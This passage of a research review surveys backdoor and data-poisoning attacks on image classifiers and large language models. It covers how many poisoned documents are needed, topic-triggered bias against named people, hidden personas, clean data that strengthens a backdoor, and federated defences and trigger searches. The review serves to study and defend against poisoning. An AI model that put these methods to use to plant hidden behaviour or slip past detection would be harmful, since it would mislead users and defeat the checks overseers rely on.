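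Each test pool contained 14 clean models and 14 poisoned models, and each poisoned model had one poisoned class. The table shows how many of the 28 models each method classified correctly. Random guessing would get about 14 right. Imagenette is a set of ten classes from ImageNet, and K-Arm is an existing detector that searches for small triggers.

| Method | CIFAR-10: normal training | CIFAR-10: adversarial, 8/255 | Imagenette: normal training | Imagenette: adversarial, 4/255 |
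|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test photographs | 26 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| Adversarial examples | 26 | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| Inverted images | 26 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| Random noise | 25 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| K-Arm | 19 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Berta and colleagues conclude that the authority should ask for adversarial training. This training improved the results by two to four models out of 28 when the probes were test photographs or adversarial examples, but by at most one with inverted images, and it made the results worse with random noise. They also chose the distance measure partly from its results on these same four pools of probes. Their method's advantage over K-Arm is much clearer.

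A company that knows the test can try to beat it by training the poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. Test photographs then reveal less, and inverted images work better. In a set of 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, some disguised this way, inverted images gave a balanced accuracy of 86% and test photographs 74%. In face recognition, when the backdoor assigned photographs of an extra person to one of 100 known people, inverted images did barely better than guessing, while probing with the training images classified 24 of 28 models correctly.

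The method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse its pool. It can also flag a company that merely trained for fewer rounds than agreed. An edge-case backdoor may change the model too little to stand out if its poisoned group is small. The 784 Southwest images are about a third as many as the 2,500 training images in a CIFAR-100 group. A federated server could not use the method in this form, because it has no trusted copy of the clients' data to train clean models on.

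### Triggers in models that no one attacked

Comparing a model with clean ones is useful partly because clean models have strange weaknesses too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 models trained on clean data and searched them for triggers. They found 315, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet network give 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images the same wrong label. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a film-review classifier label 90% of positive reviews as negative.

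Tao and colleagues call these natural backdoors. The usual definition of a backdoor requires someone to plant the behaviour, so these are closer to adversarial examples that work on many inputs at once. The total also includes some that are less alarming than others. One type of trigger worked almost every time on CIFAR-10, but it replaces half of the picture with half of another image, and a model that changes its answer in response has not obviously failed. Small patches are stronger evidence of a weakness, and the best patch found for each of 20 CIFAR-10 models worked on 88% of images on average.

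These patches undermine a common test for planted backdoors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suspect that Neural Cleanse relies on the assumption that clean models need large patches. The natural patch in the ImageNet network was about a fifth the size of a planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison. A scanner that flags small patches would therefore raise false alarms on clean models.

The weaknesses seem to come mainly from the data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models, then tried them on five others with different designs. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models had probably all learned the same superficial cues from the same photographs. Pruning hardly helped because the triggers use features that the model also needs for ordinary images. Retraining one model to resist patches reduced the patches'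 success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered the model's accuracy by two points, but it gave much less protection against triggers that change the style of the whole picture.

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, use "natural" in a different sense, to describe everyday objects that already appear in a dataset alongside whatever a model is being trained to recognise. Sunglasses, for example, might appear in photographs of many different people. Such an object is only a potential trigger, because someone must still change the labels of those photographs to create a backdoor. An attacker with access to the labels would need no new images. Wenger and colleagues report that backdoors triggered by physical objects resist most defences designed for digital patterns.

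### Planted backdoor or ordinary failure

Tao and colleagues' natural triggers are patterns added to an input, but clean models also classify unfamiliar natural inputs in consistent ways. When Berta and colleagues tested clean models on images from outside their training data, the models assigned far more of them to some classes than to others. A clean model might therefore label most Southwest planes "truck" without any attack, because its training data included none and it tends to assign unfamiliar images of that kind to "truck".

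The success rate of an edge-case attack can include errors that a clean model would also make. Swedish 7s can look like 1s, so a clean digit classifier may already misread many of them. If it misread 40% and the attacked model 90%, the attack would have added 50 percentage points. Berta and colleagues measured the clean-model baseline and found it near chance, but they had deliberately excluded the foreign group that clean models most often assigned to the target class. A real attacker could choose that group, which would make the backdoor easier to plant and to pass off as an accident.

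Suppose a model has one planted backdoor and also consistently mislabels 20 other rare groups of photographs because it never learned them. A tester who tries photographs from 1,000 rare groups, including these 21, finds 21 failures and cannot tell from the model's answers which one an attacker caused. Clean models trained on the same data can narrow the list, because failures that come from the data should often recur in them, while the planted one should not. If 18 of the 20 ordinary failures recur, three candidates remain. To identify the backdoor among them, the tester would have to look for mislabelled examples in the training data, but in federated learning those examples stay on the attacker's device.

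## Semantic and rare-topic backdoors in language models

A federated server cannot read its clients' examples, but even a company that holds all its training text may miss a backdoor, because the text can run to billions of pages. The 2020 experiments included two tasks that targeted topics, one using tweets about a film director and the other using sentences about Athens. Those models could only rate a tweet or predict a word, whereas a large language model writes whole answers, so an attacker has many more inputs and behaviours to choose from.

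### Topics as targets, attitudes as labels

Developers train a language model in two main stages, and an attacker can poison the training data in either one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of example requests and answers.

The kinds of attack on image classifiers have counterparts in text.

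| Kind of attack | Target inputs in text | Behaviour the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Random-label | A list of unrelated questions | A separate false answer to each |
| Class-to-class | Every request for one kind of task | The same bias in every answer |
| Feature-based semantic | Requests about one person, or in one style | A hostile tone |
| Trigger-based | Requests with an added string | Nonsense, or help with a harmful request |
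| Edge-case | Requests about a topic that few documents cover | A false claim or a hostile tone |

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that both the trigger and the output can be concepts instead of fixed words, and that the usual division into targeted and untargeted attacks does not cover every case in which a model writes text.

This also makes success harder to measure. Researchers can count how often an image classifier outputs "truck", but hostility is a matter of degree, so they usually use another language model to rate the answers. Instead of clean accuracy, they report scores on general knowledge tests, which would hardly change if the model's answers about one person changed in tone.

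### Why a rare topic should be cheap to corrupt

Suppose a pretraining collection has 50 clean documents about a small company and 500,000 about a famous one. For each company, an attacker adds 250 documents that repeat a false claim about it. The claim then appears in 250 of the 300 documents about the small company, or 83%. For the famous company the share is 0.05%, and the attacker would need to add about 2.5 million documents to reach 83%. A model trained to predict text tends to reproduce what most documents on a topic contain.

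Jagielski and colleagues' theorem follows the same logic, since the amount of poison needed grows with the size of the target group. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that attackers may also find it easier to saturate the available text in less widely used languages. But a model does not learn each topic separately. What it has learned about companies in general may make an odd claim about one company harder to implant, or may lead the model to apply the claim to others.

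### How many poisoned documents a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger string, then gibberish. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings.

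With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, making the models write gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 it failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the text. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

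This agrees with Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the number of poisoned examples that suffices does not depend on the amount of clean data. The theorem covers triggers that never occur in ordinary data, like the ones used here, which were an invented tag in one experiment and three Latin-sounding words in another. These triggers have no meaning, and the clean text contained practically no examples of them to contradict the poisoned ones. The result therefore does not show that 250 documents would change what a model writes about a well-known person. For a topic, the number needed probably depends on how many honest documents discuss it, even if it does not depend on the size of the whole collection.

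Souly and colleagues also found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In two poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models, training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly reduced the success rate, though not to zero. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full safety training of a commercial model.

### Backdoors about people and companies

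*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. One attack trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no added word in the request. The fine-tuning data paired questions about him with hostile answers and other questions with neutral ones. In most of the benchmark's models, 10% of the examples were poisoned. In the strongest version for each of six models, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. The rate was 95% for the smallest model, 55% for the one with 12 billion weights and 100% for the largest, so it did not rise steadily with size.

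Hughes and colleagues compare these rates with 0% to 3% on requests that are not about him. The comparison shows that the hostility is specific to the topic, but it does not measure how often an unpoisoned model would write negatively about him.

Musk is far from a rare topic, so the pretraining text must have contained a vast number of documents about him. Even so, a few hundred fine-tuning examples at most were enough to override them. The neutral examples in the fine-tuning data were about other subjects, so none of them counteracted the poison. As with the Southwest planes, the attack's success seems to depend on whether the model is trained on correct examples of the target alongside the poison.

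Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared backdoors set off by a topic with those set off by trigger words. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, to give biased answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and used another model to score the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. Averaged over topics and shares of poisoned training data, attacks with trigger words scored 0.17 to 0.22, and attacks set off by the topic alone scored 0.21 to 0.48.

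The highest scores came from an attack that used answers written by GPT-4, so better training text could explain much of the gap. With plain fine-tuning on Llama 2's own answers, topics averaged 0.21, no better than trigger words. In the basic version of that attack, poisoning 5% of the data had almost no effect, with scores of 0.11 to 0.15. Poisoning all of it gave 0.24 to 0.58, but a model trained only on hostile answers may have become hostile in general. Das and colleagues measured tone only on the chosen topic, so they could not tell whether this happened. Attacks meant to make the model more positive barely worked, probably because it was already positive.

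How far a model generalises from a few poisoned examples depends on what it has to produce. *PoisonForge* (2026) targets a kind of task and uses ten poisoned examples to teach the model to insert a certain type of item into its answers. Models trained on examples containing seven different years produced 39 on average, most of them new, whereas models trained on names mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

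### Triggers that the model infers

A backdoor can also respond to triggers that never appear in the training data. In another *ToxScreen* attack, the poisoned requests used phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and the researchers tested the model with "Joe Biden", which they had left out. In one model with 8 billion weights, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. The model seems to have learned a rule about prominent American politicians. Some of the effect may be a general loss of caution, because in one test of a refusal backdoor in the same model, a typical random word worked 53% of the time.

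Betley and colleagues (2025) studied how models generalise from narrow examples to a whole persona. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe two of their results. In the first, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned so that, when asked for a bird species, it gave one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book, and it adopted a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects too. In the second, training a model on 90 poisoned examples gave it a persona that appeared whether or not a trigger was present. When the researchers added 3,000 ordinary examples, the persona appeared only with the trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the persona as Hitler's and the trigger as a way of formatting the text. It also reports that models can learn such triggers by accident, from a feature that their bad training examples share.

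Someone reading the list of bird names would find nothing false or hostile in it, whereas every Southwest plane in the 2020 attack had a visibly wrong label.

### When clean data make a backdoor stronger

In the 2020 federated experiments, honest clients with correct examples of the rare inputs weakened the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also strengthen a backdoor.

In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but such lists can carry traces of the model that wrote them. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the request mentioned Michael,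 and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect.

| Experiment | Attack success, poison alone | Attack success, with matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| German answers for Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona, from bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful or hostile answers, from examples of cheating on tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Patched handwritten digits read as 7s | 9.8% | 60.5% |

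Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the learner cannot tell which one goes with German, and it favours the task because the task is the larger part of each example. Clean lists for other users show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*_c clean examples, the strength of the backdoor is

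L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

*q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. Consistent with this, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions in the German experiment reduced the rate to 0%. The formula does not explain why enough poisoned data sometimes worked without clean data, as it did in a second model, Gemma 3.

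The two findings are compatible because the clean data differ. In the 2020 experiment, honest clients held images of Southwest planes labelled "airplane", which contradicted the attacker's label. In the German experiment, no clean example mentioned Michael, so none contradicted the backdoor. Those clean examples are most like images of ordinary planes without the airline's colours, and the honest clients had thousands of those. These ordinary planes may have helped the model link the false label to the colours instead of to planes in general. Wang and colleagues found that their attack was usually weaker when the attacker trained on rare inputs alone, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

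The digit experiment is the closest to the earlier image attacks, but its result is narrower than the table suggests. The poisoned images were 0s to 4s with a white patch, and the patch worked on those digits almost every time, with or without clean data. The 60.5% figure is for 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, so the clean data extended an existing backdoor to new digits.

Someone who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The same might be true of a single client's data in federated learning, but Clarke and colleagues mixed all their data in one place, so they did not test this. The German backdoor also disappeared when they replaced the optimiser AdamW with plain gradient descent, which the original federated averaging method uses on its clients.

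### Poison spread across honest clients

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied federated instruction tuning, in which several organisations (clients) fine-tune a language model together without sharing their data. All the clients are honest, but each has unknowingly collected poisoned examples from its users. The main tests used 25 clients, each with 10% of its data poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make the model include a fixed sentence containing a malicious link in its answers. The table gives attack success rates on WebQA, a set of factual questions.

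| Trigger | No defence | Krum | Trimmed mean | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings such as "cf" | 98.1% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 0% |
| An added sentence | 95.4% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 0% |
| Several words in different places | 21.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% | 0% |
| The style of the Bible | 92.3% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 0% |

Krum and the trimmed mean filter out unusual client updates, but here every client's update carries some of the backdoor, so there is no unusual one to reject.

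ProtegoFed filters the examples before training starts, and the clients do most of the work.

1. Each client calculates how each of its examples would change one small part of the model, and converts that change into frequencies, much as software splits a sound into pitches.
2. It groups similar examples and sends the server only the average of the largest group.
3. The server groups these averages and returns the average of the main group.
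4. Each client uses this as a reference point, groups its examples again and trains only on those in the same group as the reference.

In the main tests, the defence found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and cut the attack success rate to 0% for all four triggers on all four datasets. On unpoisoned data, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It fails if most of the data on every client are poisoned. It also discards some clean examples. In the hardest setting, where some clients could hold mostly poisoned data, the reported scores suggest that nearly half of the examples it removed on one dataset were clean. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether those examples were about unusual topics.

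None of the four triggers was a topic. This matters because the defence relies on networks learning unusually fast when many different inputs lead to one fixed output, whereas a backdoor that makes a model hostile to one person produces a different answer each time. Zhao and colleagues tried an attack with four possible outputs, and the defence found only 62% of the poisoned examples. But that attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so it was a poor test. The hostile answers in *ToxScreen* show that backdoors with varied outputs can work well.

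### Searching for a trigger in the finished model

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether a defender could find the trigger with access to the model but not to its training data. They mixed the real trigger into a list of about 24,000 random words and word fragments. They then inserted each candidate into about 150 requests and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed, which takes around 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based search methods never found it.

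These figures overstate a defender's chances, because the defender would not normally have the real trigger on the list. In some models, many harmless words also set off the behaviour, and in one of these the trigger ranked only 345th. A backdoor tied to a person is even harder to find, because testers have to suspect that person before they ask the right questions. The backdoor's tendency to spread to other people may help testers. A tester who tried Obama's name on the model with the Biden backdoor would have seen that something was wrong.

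*Propaganda AI* (2025) proposes an audit that needs no list of triggers. The audit prompts several models about the same concepts and flags any model whose answers are unusually uniform and differ from the others'. This resembles the comparison with clean models that Berta and colleagues used for images, except that here the other models may also be backdoored. The paper treats a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a backdoor.

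Das and colleagues skipped the search and tried to remove the bias directly. One method retrained the model so that its internal values changed more smoothly from layer to layer, and the other replaced suspicious words with words from a trusted second model. Both reduced the bias, but caused either a substantial loss of general ability or a lot of extra computation.

### Which image results carry over

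The best-supported parallel is that a backdoor is easier to plant when no clean example contradicts it. This was true of the meaningless strings in Souly and colleagues' work and of the hostile answers about Musk. Semantic backdoors also tend to spread to similar inputs in both kinds of model.

Other findings have only weak support from experiments on text. Neurotoxin found limited evidence that backdoors on rarer phrases last longer, but none of the newer experiments on topics measured how long the backdoor lasts once honest training resumes. They also didn't test a malicious client that keeps its update small to get past Krum, or check whether a defence excludes honest organisations with unusual subject matter, such as a hospital that treats a rare disease.

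These experiments don't directly test the claim about rare topics either, because the people and companies in them were all famous. Researchers could test it by inventing a person, training separate models on 0, 10, 1,000 or 100,000 honest documents about them, and adding the same 250 poisoned documents each time. If honest documents protect a topic, the backdoor should weaken as their number grows.
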